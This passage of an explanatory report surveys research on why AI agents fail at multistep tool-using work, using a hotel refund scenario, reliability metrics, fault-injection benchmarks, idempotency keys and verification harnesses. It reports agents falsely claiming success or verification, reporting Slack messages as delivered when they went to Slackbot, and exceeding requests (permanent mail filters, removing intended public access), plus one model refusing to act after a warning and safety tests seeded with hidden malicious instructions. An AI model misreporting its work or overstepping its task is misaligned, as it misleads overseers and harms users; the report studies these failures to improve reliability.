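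The same analysis shows that an agent's closing message reveals little about whether the workflow succeeded. In 84.9% of failed attempts, the agent finished normally, with a final message that asked no question. In 67.2% of all failed attempts, it had also made at least one change and its last tool response contained no explicit error, so a reviewer who checked only for those signs would approve about two-thirds of the failures.

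Tool problems make up a larger share of the failures of strong models. They account for 97.0% of failures for GPT-6 Astra and 96.4% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 62.5% for the small model Qwen3.5-9B. But Claude Opus 5 fails only about a third of its attempts, so failures with tool problems make up about 32% of all its attempts, compared with 59% for Qwen3.5-9B. The larger share therefore doesn't mean that strong models handle tools worse.

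A few of the failures may not be the agent's fault. Two judge models reviewed 19,390 messages from the simulated customers and flagged 6.3% as unsupported by the facts of the task. Almost one conversation in ten contained a flagged message. The true rate is probably lower, because human reviewers confirmed the judges' flags much less often than their approvals. Still, a customer who invents a detail can mislead even a careful agent.

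### Two models, two ways to fail

The XLANG researchers found five recurring problems in their traces. Agents missed information, reacted too slowly to a moving screen, mishandled specialised files, didn't verify their results and forgot details over time. The traces above illustrate all of these except mishandling specialised files. In one example of that problem, an agent had to rebuild a metal bracket from an engineering drawing. After 202 steps, its bracket looked right but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter, and the agent earned 35% of the credit. This error comes at least partly from a lack of knowledge or skill, which more careful execution wouldn't fix.

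The researchers found these problems by reading traces and don't report how many failures each one accounts for, so the list isn't a ranking. Their comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is more informative because it shows the two models failing the same task for different reasons.

GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on those and about 37% on the graphical interface. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the code inside the spreadsheet file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new purchases. Claude Opus 4.7 preserved the protected row but missed a late approval for one request.

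The pattern was similar when the task called for a slide animation built with a presentation program's "Morph" effect. GPT-5.5 watched the tutorial, then produced a series of images that looked like the animation but weren't editable slide objects. Claude Opus 4.7 spent a long time searching and editing by hand in the program, and also ended up with pictures that only approximated the animation.

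An agent that works directly on files can move quickly, but it can break structure that the application would have protected. Working through the interface preserves more of that structure but takes many more steps, and the agent can lose something at any of them. Neither model had a clear advantage. GPT-5.5 scored zero on fewer tasks (19% against 31%), while Claude Opus 4.7 completed slightly more tasks. Each model attempted each task only once in this comparison, so some of the difference could be luck.

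### Planning or execution?

Researchers who count failures disagree about whether agents fail mostly by planning badly or by carrying out their plans badly. Execution errors seem to be more common in Thinkingbox's figures, but Wang, Bai and colleagues found that planning errors made up a larger share of failures as tasks got longer.

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) used the same categories to classify 397 records of failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. The results depend a lot on the source. The rows below overlap because each failure has a stage, a type of ability and a specific cause.

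| Failures that | Papers | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| arose while the agent was carrying out the task | 30.7% | 77.3% |
| arose in planning | 24.9% | 5.9% |
| came from the model or its training | 30.2% | 6.0% |
| involved taking actions, such as tool calls | 17.4% | 65.5% |
| involved reasoning | 27.7% | 10.8% |
| came from an outside tool or API | 2.8% | 26.3% |

Neither column shows how often these failures happen in practice, as Li, Bahsoon and Chen warn. People file bug reports about problems they can see, such as a timeout or a crash, but may never complain about an agent that plans poorly and returns a mediocre answer. The search terms add to this bias, since they included "timeout", "crash", "wrong tool" and "invalid output".

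Papers have the opposite bias. Researchers often build tests to strain an agent's planning. TravelPlanner, one example in the review by Albayaydh and colleagues, requires agents to arrange a trip that meets many conditions at once, and GPT-4 succeeded on only 0.6% of tasks. Researchers also try to keep the services in their tests running, so outages rarely appear in their results.

The gap between the sources barely changed when the researchers left out the ten GitHub projects with the most failures, so a few unusual projects don't explain it. It also barely changed when they kept only the 22 papers with experiments on language-model agents. These checks make the gap more credible, but they can't remove a bias that affects all of GitHub or all papers.

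The classification rule probably also moves some planning errors into the execution row. Li, Bahsoon and Chen assign a failure to the stage where the mistake was made if the record shows it, and otherwise to the stage where it first became visible. A bug report may well include an error message but not the agent's plan. If the hotel's agent never planned to update the staff calendar, a report might include only the fact that it didn't call the calendar service.

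"Execution" also covers more in the table than it does in this report. The largest group of GitHub failures is 771 in which an action went wrong during the task. In 61% of them, the main responsibility lay outside the agent, for example with an API that had changed or was unavailable. The other 39% make up about a quarter of all GitHub failures, which is still several times the share that arose in planning but far below the 77.3% in the table.

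Thinkingbox can't show whether execution errors outnumber planning errors, because it has no category for planning. The failure of Daniel's agent was classified as "tool usage", but the underlying mistake may have been that the agent never planned to remove his old permission first. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by giving models the plan and the knowledge, and the models still made mistakes, which shows that execution errors are real. No count so far shows that they outnumber planning errors in ordinary work. The records from papers and GitHub also mostly end in mid-2025, so they describe older agents.

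### Which step was to blame?

Suppose the hotel's agent opens Dana's October booking by mistake at step 6. It moves that booking to 19 June at step 11 and issues a refund based on the wrong price at step 15. Nothing seems odd until step 17, when the agent looks for the calendar entry and finds an October stay. Someone reviewing the trace could reasonably name the original mistake, the damage or the first visible sign as the point of failure.

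Agents often fix their early mistakes, so blaming the first one, though simple, can misidentify the cause of a failure. The agent that searched for Sarah's ticket by email address corrected its error within two calls, and the attempt failed for another reason. Bi and colleagues therefore look for the decisive error, which they define as the one whose later effects best explain the bad outcome. Saeidi and colleagues also judge the whole attempt, so that errors the agent recovers from don't count as causes. Both approaches rely on a language model to judge what would have happened without a given error.

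Bi and colleagues avoided that judgement by inserting a single fault, such as an ignored instruction or an early stop, into attempts that had succeeded. The fault made the task fail, so they knew which step was responsible. Their purpose-built diagnostic tool found the right step in at most 54% of these cases. On 58 failures from hand-built agent systems, where people had labelled the faulty step, it was right in at most 34%. Inserted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, because the rest of the attempt is sound.

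People also have trouble classifying failures. Li, Bahsoon and Chen measured how well two people agreed when they classified the same failures independently, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the GitHub records, agreement was between 0.65 and 0.71, depending on what they were classifying. In a pilot, before the researchers refined their definitions, it was only 0.3 to 0.4.

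Imperfect labels for the cause of a failure can still help someone decide where to look. In a sample of 50 GitHub failures, 17 had a visible fix. Researchers blamed ten of those 17 on something outside the agent, and programmers fixed all ten by changing something outside it. The researchers blamed the other seven on the agent, and programmers fixed four in the agent itself and three through its configuration, framework or documentation. The sample is tiny, and the researchers may have seen the fixes when they assigned the blame.

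Opening the right booking would have prevented the wrong refund, and so would comparing the booking's dates with those in Dana's email before changing anything. The hotel can therefore repair the workflow without deciding which mistake was the true cause.

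## How dependable is an agent when a task is repeated or a service misbehaves?

An agent with a good average success rate can still complete a task on one attempt and fail on the next. It can also become much less capable when a service stops working normally, especially if the service returns a wrong value instead of an error.

Suppose two agents each complete 80% of the hotel's requests. The first always succeeds with ordinary date changes and always fails with group bookings, which make up a fifth of the requests, so the hotel can give group bookings to its staff and leave the rest to the agent. The second fails one time in five on every kind of request, so the staff have to check everything. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that average accuracy measures what a system can do, but not how likely it is to work correctly and without unacceptable side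 effects each time someone relies on it.

### A score for consistency

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure the difference between two such agents. They tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench, and ran each task five times. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent works in an airline's customer service and can change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because another group had found errors in the other 24.

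For each task, they calculate

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. If an agent completes Dana's booking change in four runs out of five, *p* is 0.8 and the score is (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36. Three successes out of five give only 0.04. The agent's overall score is the average across all tasks.

An agent that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect outcome consistency score of 1, just as it would for five successes, whereas pass^k gives credit only for repeated success. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeded only 16.7% of the time but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, mostly because it failed consistently.

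The scores also look better than they should, because five runs are too few to show how unpredictable an agent is. An agent whose success was a coin toss on every task would average 0.20, not zero. The 15 agents scored between 0.55 and 0.87. (Figures from an early version of the paper are too low, because an error in the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results.)

### Reliability and accuracy

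Outcome consistency is one of 12 measures, which Rabanser and colleagues sort into four groups:

- Consistency also covers whether the agent takes similar steps each time and uses similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness compares the agent's normal accuracy with its accuracy when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results.
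- Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the consequences are.

The overall reliability score averages the first three groups. It leaves safety as a separate measure because an average could hide the disastrous actions of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly overall, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87.

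Reliability improves less than accuracy, but those ranges exaggerate the difference because even the worst agent has a high reliability score. From the least to the most accurate agent, the failure rate falls by about three-quarters, from 83% to 20%, while the gap between reliability and a perfect score falls by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15.

Much of the improvement in reliability may also reflect higher accuracy. Between the same two agents, consistency rises only from 0.72 to 0.77, while predictability rises from 0.43 to 0.81. The predictability score penalises confident failures, so it tends to rise when an agent fails less often. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would score 0.33 if it completed 17% of them and 0.83 if it completed 80%, although in both cases its confidence would be no help in telling successes from failures.

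A better test of an agent's stated confidence is how often it is higher for a task the agent completes than for one it fails. Guessing would score 0.5, and the most accurate agent on the tracker scored 0.54, so its stated confidence would hardly help the hotel decide which bookings to check.

Robustness scores were mostly high, but surprisingly, rewording a request often reduced accuracy more than breaking a tool did. The reworded requests kept the original meaning but had the typos, abbreviations and fragments of ordinary messages. Agents kept 76% to 96% of their normal accuracy on them, compared with 81% to 100% when tools failed.

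In the τ-bench tasks, recent models broke the rules less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. A language model judged these violations, so the counts are less certain than the completion rates.

The newest models on the tracker are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all from April and May 2026. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker doesn't yet include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. On ShellBench, about a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's sets of three attempts still included both successes and failures.

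### Injected faults

Agents may have scored well with broken tools because of the kind of fault tested. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults at random with a probability of 20%, so a second try would probably get past most of them. Agents do much worse on two other tests, where the faults are harder to get past.

In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 1,106 tasks, such as adding up the calories in a meal or finding a discount code that several shops accept. They wrote working tools for each task and then added one of five types of fault. Agents could still solve every task, for example by retrying, using another tool or converting a value to the right format. The table shows how often they gave the right answer.

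| Fault | What goes wrong | Average of 12 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation error | The tool receives an incomplete or altered request | 26.0% | 35.3% |
| Cross-source conflict | Several tools return incomplete or contradictory information | 31.9% | 46.0% |
| Execution failure | The tool times out or crashes | 32.6% | 45.7% |
| Specification drift | The tool no longer matches its documentation | 42.3% | 51.8% |
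| Output drift | The right value arrives in an unexpected format | 58.1% | 75.0% |

Tian and colleagues ran five models on 200 of the tasks with and without the faults. The faults lowered success rates by roughly 35 to 50 percentage points. That comparison combines all five fault types, so it doesn't show the drop for each one. The rows of the table also cover different tasks, which may explain part of the difference between them.

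The test's rules made recovery harder than usual. The agent had ten rounds per task, with one tool call allowed in each, and was told to retry a failed tool only once unless it had a hint. An agent in a real harness could wait and try a third time, so the figure for timeouts and crashes may be too pessimistic.

The most common response to a first failed call was to call the same tool again, which agents did in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model. The models that did this most weren't consistently more successful. Repeating a call helps after a brief outage, but not if the tool now expects a different unit or the middleware keeps dropping an argument.

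To test whether the agents could recover, Tian and colleagues let them try again at the tasks they had failed. Ten more rounds with no further help raised success by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short hint about the fault raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points and recovered most of the loss. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 84.0% with hints, but only 52.0% with extra rounds.

Tian and colleagues conclude that the agents' main problem is recognising what has gone wrong. Their experiment supports this but probably overstates the effect of diagnosis, because a hint also let the agent retry more than once. Some hints may also have told the agent what to do, since the agents' instructions mention hints that require a particular input or a change of format.

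### Visible and silent faults

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares visible and silent faults more directly. Its 327 tasks are set in a retail business with 1,665 tools. The agent can't see the full list of tools, so it has to search for ones that turn the information it has into the information it needs. The shortest solution to each task takes five to nine tool calls.

The researchers then replaced some of the useful tools, always leaving at least one route to the answer. Suppose the agent needs a tool that looks up the status of a refund. It might find one of three substitutes:

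- a tool that looks identical but returns an error, such as "endpoint unavailable"
- a tool that looks identical but returns a false value, such as a refund status of "tuna"
- a tool with a similar name that does something else, such as looking up the status of the order.

Liu and colleagues tested four models with each type of fault, keeping the tasks and the blocked tools the same. All four did worst with the silent fault, where the tool returned a false value.

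In the test that mixed the three types, agents that had called a faulty tool never used an error message as input for a later call. However, they used the false value from a silent fault in 42.2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9%. The tools with similar names caused little trouble, because agents could usually tell from the description that a tool was unsuitable.

An agent that passes on an error as easy to catch as "Tuna" will probably also accept a plausible wrong value, such as last year's price for 19 June from the hotel's booking system.

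Visible faults can also cause failures. In the tests by Tian and colleagues, agents found the right answer in only about a third of the tasks with timeouts and crashes. In *PlanBench-XL*, agents that received an error sometimes kept searching for tools that depended on the missing result, instead of looking for another route.

Success depends heavily on the length of that other route. GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of tasks without blocked tools, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when the only remaining route was the longest. Part of the last drop comes from the length of the solution rather than from trouble recovering from faults, since tasks with longer solutions were harder even when every tool was available.

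Models also differ in how they end a failed attempt. When tools were blocked, GPT-5.4 ended 80.6% of its failures by saying that it couldn't find the answer, although it had been told that every task had one. Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong value in 71.7% of its failures. The completion rate counts both kinds of failure as zero, but the hotel would much rather have an agent hand Dana's request back than email her the wrong price.

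### A refund paid twice

Both fault tests grade an answer, so an unnecessary second call does no damage in them, but at step 15 of Dana's booking change it could cost the hotel another $45.

If the refund request times out, the agent can't tell whether the request or only the reply was lost. Dana needs a retry to get her refund if the request was lost, but a retry would pay her twice if only the reply was lost. The payment system could process the second refund because $375 of her original $420 payment would still be refundable.

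The agent could look for an existing refund before sending another. This usually works, but the payment system may still be processing the first request. The search then finds nothing, the agent sends a second request, and both go through.

A more dependable solution is a request identifier, which programmers call an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Many payment systems let the sender attach an identifier to each request:

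```json
{ "name": "refund_payment",
  "arguments": { "payment_id": "P-8812",
                 "amount": 45.00,
                 "request_id": "reyes-date-change-1" } }
```

The payment system stores the identifier with the result. If a second request arrives with the same identifier, the system returns the stored result and doesn't pay again. The agent can then retry without knowing what happened to its first request.

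A payment system can recognize a retried refund only if the retry carries the same identifier as the first call. If the model makes up a new identifier for each call, the system treats the retry as a separate refund. It is safer for the harness to create the identifier before the first call and save it outside the model's context, so that it isn't lost when the context is summarized and a restarted agent can find it.

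Each intended refund also needs its own identifier, not one tied to a customer or an amount. If Dana changes her dates again in July and is owed another $45, reusing the old identifier would return June's confirmation and pay her nothing. Payment systems may eventually delete identifiers, so a retry a week later might not be safe. An identifier also doesn't prevent a refund of the wrong amount. If the agent requests $54 instead of $45, the payment system will refund $54 once.

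Rare duplicate refunds barely lower an agent's average completion rate. Suppose one refund request in 100 times out, half of those have already gone through, and the agent always retries without an identifier that would let the service recognize the repeat. The agent will pay one refund in 200 twice. A hotel with 40 requests a month would see a duplicate about every five months, and the agent's completion rate would fall by half a percentage point.

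### Why there is no single undo

A program can group several changes to a single database into a transaction. Either all of them take effect or none do, even if something fails halfway through.

Dana's request involves a booking system, a payment company, a calendar, a customer database and an email provider. Each keeps its own data, and different companies may run them. A transaction across all of them would require each one to prepare its change, wait until the others were ready, and then confirm. Ordinary business services rarely offer this to outside programs, and an email provider can't take back a message that has reached the recipient's inbox.

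The agent therefore has to reverse each change separately, and each reversal is a new action that can fail.

| Completed change | How to reverse it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Booking moved to 19 June | Move it back to 12 June | Another guest has taken the room |
| $45 refunded | Charge Dana $45 | The hotel needs her permission, or her card is declined |
| Calendar entry moved | Move it back | Staff have already changed their shifts |
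| Confirmation emailed | Send a correction | Dana has already bought a train ticket |

Starting again can be just as risky as undoing. Suppose the agent stops after changing the dates at step 11, and a new agent starts over from step 1. The new agent opens the booking, which now shows the June 19 stay at $360. It mistakes this for the old price, looks up the new price, which is also $360, and adds the $15 fee. It concludes that Dana owes the hotel $15, when the hotel owes her $45.

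Every lookup in the second attempt returns correct information, but the new agent makes a mistake because it assumes that nobody has started the job. To continue safely, it needs a record of the original price and the changes already made.

### Side effects and task success

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in simulated versions of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack. It has 20 tasks that measure ordinary success and 24 that measure safety. In the safety tasks, an agent can do harm by deleting protected emails, sharing confidential files or changing a contract without approval. Software grades the final state. An agent that does nothing in a safety task scores zero, and one that does harm can score as low as −1.

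The table covers six models run in the OpenClaw harness, with instructions for using each service and general rules, some about safety. Each model tried every task five times.

| Model | Success on ordinary tasks | Unsafe action on safety tasks | Safety tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 23% | 50% |
| GLM-5 | 60% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 10% | 48% |
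| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 13% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 7% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39% | 23% | 26% |

The most and least successful models did harm equally often, so a higher success rate didn't guarantee safer behaviour. But the estimates are too uncertain to show that success and safety are unrelated. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's rate of unsafe actions runs from 8% to 40%, and no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

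A low rate of unsafe actions can also mean that the agent did little. GPT-5.4 refused to act in 39 attempts after receiving a warning that authentication was disabled, but in Codex it received the same warning and continued. Without the instructions and rules, the six models succeeded on 0% to 8% of ordinary tasks and took unsafe actions in 0% to 4% of safety attempts, mostly because they lacked the information needed to use the services, whether to finish a task or to do damage.

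Li and colleagues designed the safety tasks to provoke harm, and some contain malicious instructions hidden in emails or documents, so these rates don't mean that 7% to 23% of everyday jobs would end in harm. They also measured success and unsafe actions on different tasks, so the results don't show how often an agent finishes a job and causes damage along the way. They cite a separate study in which this happened in up to 41% of otherwise successful runs.

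Agents caused some of the harm by doing more than the user wanted. Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to clean up an inbox once, but it created more than 23 permanent filters that would keep sorting new mail. When asked to restrict access to sensitive files, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also removed public access to a blog draft that its owner had shared on purpose.

Other agents handled a visible error badly. GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to send Slack messages and got an error that the channel didn't exist. They sent the messages to Slackbot, Slack's automated assistant, instead and reported that the intended person had received them. At the hotel, a mistake like this could leave Dana without her confirmation while the staff believed she had it.

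The success rate was 23 points lower on tasks with several services than on tasks with one, and unsafe actions were about 10 points more common. Li and colleagues can't attribute the whole difference to the number of services, because the tasks with several services may also have been more complicated in other ways. Their simulated services have no delays or payments, so we can't tell from the results how often an agent would refund Dana twice.

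## What makes agents finish more often?

In controlled tests, agents have had higher completion rates when they could write code, had documentation for the services they used, or were trained to repair their own mistakes. Checking the work before finishing also helps, but checks find missing work more easily than wrong values. Voting on every step has allowed a system to complete a million steps without an error, but only on a puzzle unusually well suited to the method.

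### Checking before finishing

An agent that reopens Dana's booking, refund and calendar entry before replying to her can still fix whatever it missed. In the earlier repair calculation, fixing three-quarters of errors raised success over 100 steps from 13% to 61%, so the benefit of a check depends heavily on how many errors it finds.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured how accurately ten command-line agents judge their own work. They located the moment when each agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt its files as they were then, and ran the official tests on them to check the agent's verdict.

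The agents checked more than 99% of their solutions. They caught 61% of the wrong ones and fixed 49% of those they caught, so checking corrected roughly three in ten wrong solutions. When a check found no problem, the solution was correct only 52% of the time. Even so, the share of correct solutions rose by 25 percentage points on average between the first complete version and the final one.

One reason for the missed errors is that an agent usually has to invent its own check. If it doesn't know about the hotel's $15 fee, it will calculate a refund of $60, look up the refund, find $60 and conclude that the amount is correct. In *DeployBench* (2026), a test of installing and running research software, agents chose to stop in 102 of 181 failed runs, and in 60 of those they reported success. Many had run a real check, but on the wrong target or with a weaker standard than the official one.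 *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reviewed 45 failed command-line tasks. In 35 of them the agent wrote a final report, and in all 35 reports it claimed to have verified every requirement.

A separate checker can prevent some of these failures. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which a fresh agent inspects the saved result. The checker sees the user's request, the files and the application data, but not the first agent's plan or messages. If it finds a gap, it sends the first agent back to work, up to three times. In one run, it found that the first agent had saved only 8 of 14 calendar events.

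Hiding the messages is sensible, because *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that model judges take a confident closing message as evidence of success. But the checker still approved 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, mostly because it couldn't work out the correct values. It would probably notice if Dana's refund were missing, but it could easily approve a refund of the wrong amount, such as $54.

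A stricter harness can require evidence that the work is complete before letting an agent stop. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested this rule with agents that started from deliberately unfinished work. They stopped too early in 40 of 66 runs under an ordinary controller and in none under the evidence rule. Preventing an early stop gives an agent another chance, but it still has to know how to finish. In a smaller test with unfamiliar faults, agents completed 31 of 36 runs under the rule and 30 of 36 under the controller.

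Checks also help some models more than others. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) reports that checking the real state of the service cut false claims at the end of a run by about 28 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs. The check made no difference for a GPT model that already reported its results cautiously.

The harness can also check each call as it happens. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a read-only check that returns "true", "false" or "unknown". "Unknown" covers cases such as a refund that is still processing.

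### Code instead of separate calls

Besides carrying identifiers from one call to the next, a script can repeat an operation over 50 records and return only the answer.

In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) compared scripts with separate tool calls in a simulated company with 42 tools, and fixed the main analysis in advance. The table shows the percentage of the 119 tasks that each model completed.

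| Model | Separate calls | Scripts | Scripts, return values not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6 | 89.1 | 66.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1 | 55.5 | 16.0 |

Scripts also used 70% to 90% fewer tokens. Gemma's small gain could be due to chance. For the last column, Rai removed the descriptions of what each tool returns, and two of the three models then did worse with scripts than with separate calls. A script has to name the field it will read before the response arrives, while an agent making one call at a time can look at the response first. These were fairly small models with reasoning turned off, so larger ones may need the descriptions less.

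In *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), Mak, Suresh and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon tested stronger models on 174 tasks in a simulated software company, giving them either 60 ready-made tools or a command line where they could run any code. The command line raised Claude Opus 4.8's completion rate from 24.1% to 50.6% and GPT-5.5's from 25.3% to 47.7%. It also cut the cost per task, from $1.20 to $0.37 for Claude and from $0.66 to $0.56 for GPT-5.5. On professional analysis in banking, consulting and law, the gains were only five to six points.

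Most of the improvement disappeared when the models' programs could only call the ready-made tools. Claude then completed 29.9% of the software company's tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 24.1%. The freedom of the command line therefore seems to have mattered more than combining tool calls in a program. But the researchers had to design the 60 tools themselves because the original test has none, and a better set might have narrowed the gap.

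An unrestricted command line is risky around payments. The agent can do anything its account permits, and a faulty loop could send 40 wrong refunds before anyone sees the first. Mak and colleagues recommend the command line where a company can isolate it, and restricted programs where policy requires a fixed list of tools. A hotel would want restricted programs for refunds. For strong models, there is better evidence that restricted programs reduce token use than that they help agents finish more work.

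### Documentation

Pysklo and colleagues ran their nine models on all 224 tasks with three amounts of documentation. In the basic version, the prompt contained little more than the service's name and address. The second version added documentation for that service, and the third added documentation for all four services in the test.

Relevant documentation raised the share of tasks passed by 7.0 percentage points on average. The gain was 14.0 points for Box and only 0.5 for Slack, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Within Box, documentation helped most with the new "hub" feature, which most of the models had probably never seen in training. It raised partial-credit scores by 19.0 points on hub tasks and 3.4 points on the other Box tasks. By the same logic, a hotel should start by documenting what no model could have learned elsewhere, such as its change fee and the odd field names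 in its booking system.

Documentation makes the prompt longer. The basic prompt had about 400 tokens, the relevant documentation took 3,200 to 10,000, and the full set took about 22,300. The full set raised the pass rate by 6.8 points, almost as much as the relevant documentation did, but it lowered several models' partial-credit scores on Linear, the project-management service. Relevant documentation alone did not clearly lower those scores, so the unrelated pages may have distracted the models.

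Reading the documentation didn't help agents that left out part of a task. A language model classified the errors in these runs, and none of the attempts it marked as incomplete recovered, with or without documentation.

### Records outside the context

The harness can store requirements and identifiers separately and show them to the model again when it needs them. Yang and colleagues do this with a checklist that the harness adds to the prompt on every turn, even after summarising older messages. Their main agent also passes some subtasks to fresh agents, which send back short reports, so the details of a long search don't fill the main agent's context.

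Claude Opus 4.8 completed 26.9% of OSWorld 2.0's tasks in this harness, compared with 20.6% in the standard one. The cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80. But the new harness also replaced most of the clicking with code and added the separate checker, so we can't credit the checklist with the improvement.

The evidence for storing requirements comes mostly from observing how agents fail. Wang, Bai and colleagues recommend tracking constraints explicitly because forgotten ones became a bigger problem as tasks got longer, but they didn't test whether tracking helps. Forgetting also doesn't explain every failure. In *Finding the Right Fit*, the agent failed 45 of 63 tasks, though the harness had to compress its context in only one.

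Adding more to the prompt can also do harm. Serval's list of earlier codes reduced duplicate errors but made the model lose count. Saeidi and colleagues found that the best memory size for retail customer service was three times the best size for an airline. If the agent wrongly records Dana's new date as 9 June, every later step will use that date, so a stored mistake is in one respect worse than a forgotten fact.

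### Helpers chosen for the failures

Saeidi and colleagues' main proposal, FAMA, adds helper agents only for the problems the main agent has. The main agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. Language models then sort its failures into types, such as broken rules or misread tool results, and choose helpers to address the common ones. The helpers add information before the main agent decides what to do, for example by listing the relevant rules or simplifying a long response, but they don't operate the services.

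FAMA, which gives an agent selected helpers, was compared on τ-bench with an agent that reasons before each action but has no helpers. Averaged across four Qwen models, FAMA raised the completion rate from 26% to 33% on airline tasks and from 31% to 39% on retail tasks. Choosing the helpers mattered, since Qwen3-32B completed 38.0% of retail tasks alone, 26.9% in an earlier system that used all its helpers, and 40.5% with the selected ones. FAMA used about 30% more tokens than the agent alone, while the earlier system used 50% to 58% more.

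FAMA didn't always help. Qwen3-32B completed 30.4% of airline tasks alone and 26.8% with FAMA. The helpers ran on a 72-billion-parameter model, larger than three of the four main models, so some of the gain elsewhere may come from a bigger model's advice. The researchers also selected the helpers using failures from the same tests on which they measured the improvement. These results therefore give little basis for guessing how much a leading model would gain.

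### Training on repairs

Training can improve the model itself, and seems to be why reasoning models resisted self-conditioning. Luo and colleagues used it to address the weak checking they had found. They let a small model work until it had a complete solution, then had a stronger model take over to check it, fix it and check it again. They kept only the successful attempts and trained the small model on the stronger model's part.

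This method raised the completion rates of three Qwen3.5 models on command-line tasks by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points. It beat training on the stronger model's complete attempts by 4.5 to 8.6 points, probably because the small models practised repairing the kinds of mistakes they make. Training on complete attempts also made the models markedly worse at a separate programming test, but this method did not.

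Command-line tasks are quite different from bookings and refunds. *WEFT* (2026) describes training on more general tool use, in which software grades practice attempts by what the tools return and how databases and files change. Another agent examines the failures to determine whether the model, the task or the grader was at fault, since training against a faulty grader would teach the model the wrong behaviour. This method requires many tasks and access to the model's weights, so it is practical for developers but not for hotels.

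### Human approval

A hotel can require a manager to approve an action before the agent takes it, but requiring approval for every step would defeat the purpose of using an agent. If the agent handles 40 booking changes a month, each with 20 steps, and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving every step would take nearly seven hours a month. Approving only the refunds would take 20 minutes.

*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes a way to ask people for approval less often. Before each action that changes data, another model estimates the chance that the action shouldn't go ahead. If that chance reaches a set threshold, the software blocks the action and can pass the decision to a person. A low threshold stops more mistakes but also interrupts more correct work. The agent's own confidence would be a poor substitute for this estimate, since even the most accurate agent on Princeton's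 tracker was barely better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. It is safer to choose approval points by how much harm a mistake would do.

A manager can catch an agent's mistake only if the approval screen shows the information needed to check it. For example, "Refund Dana Reyes $54?" looks reasonable unless the manager can also see the old price, new price and fee. The manager also can't review a calendar change that the agent never proposes.

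### A vote on every step

Suppose a model gets a step right 99% of the time, and three independent attempts vote on the answer. The majority is right if all three attempts are right or exactly two are:

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997.

Accuracy per step rises from 99% to about 99.97%, which raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 97%. This requires three times as many model calls.

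Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this much further with the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, treats each move as a separate job:

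1. The software gives a fresh copy of the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move.
2. The model returns one move and the position that results from it.
3. The software discards any response that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such responses tend to come from a confused model.
4. It collects more responses until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then passes the winning position to the next step.

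If *p* is the chance that a single response is right, and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer reaches a lead of *k* votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*).

The researchers used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. Its error rate on short responses was around one in 1,000. With a three-vote lead, the formula gives about one wrong decision in a billion and a 99.9% chance of completing the whole puzzle. MAKER completed it without an error. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle would need only a slightly larger lead.

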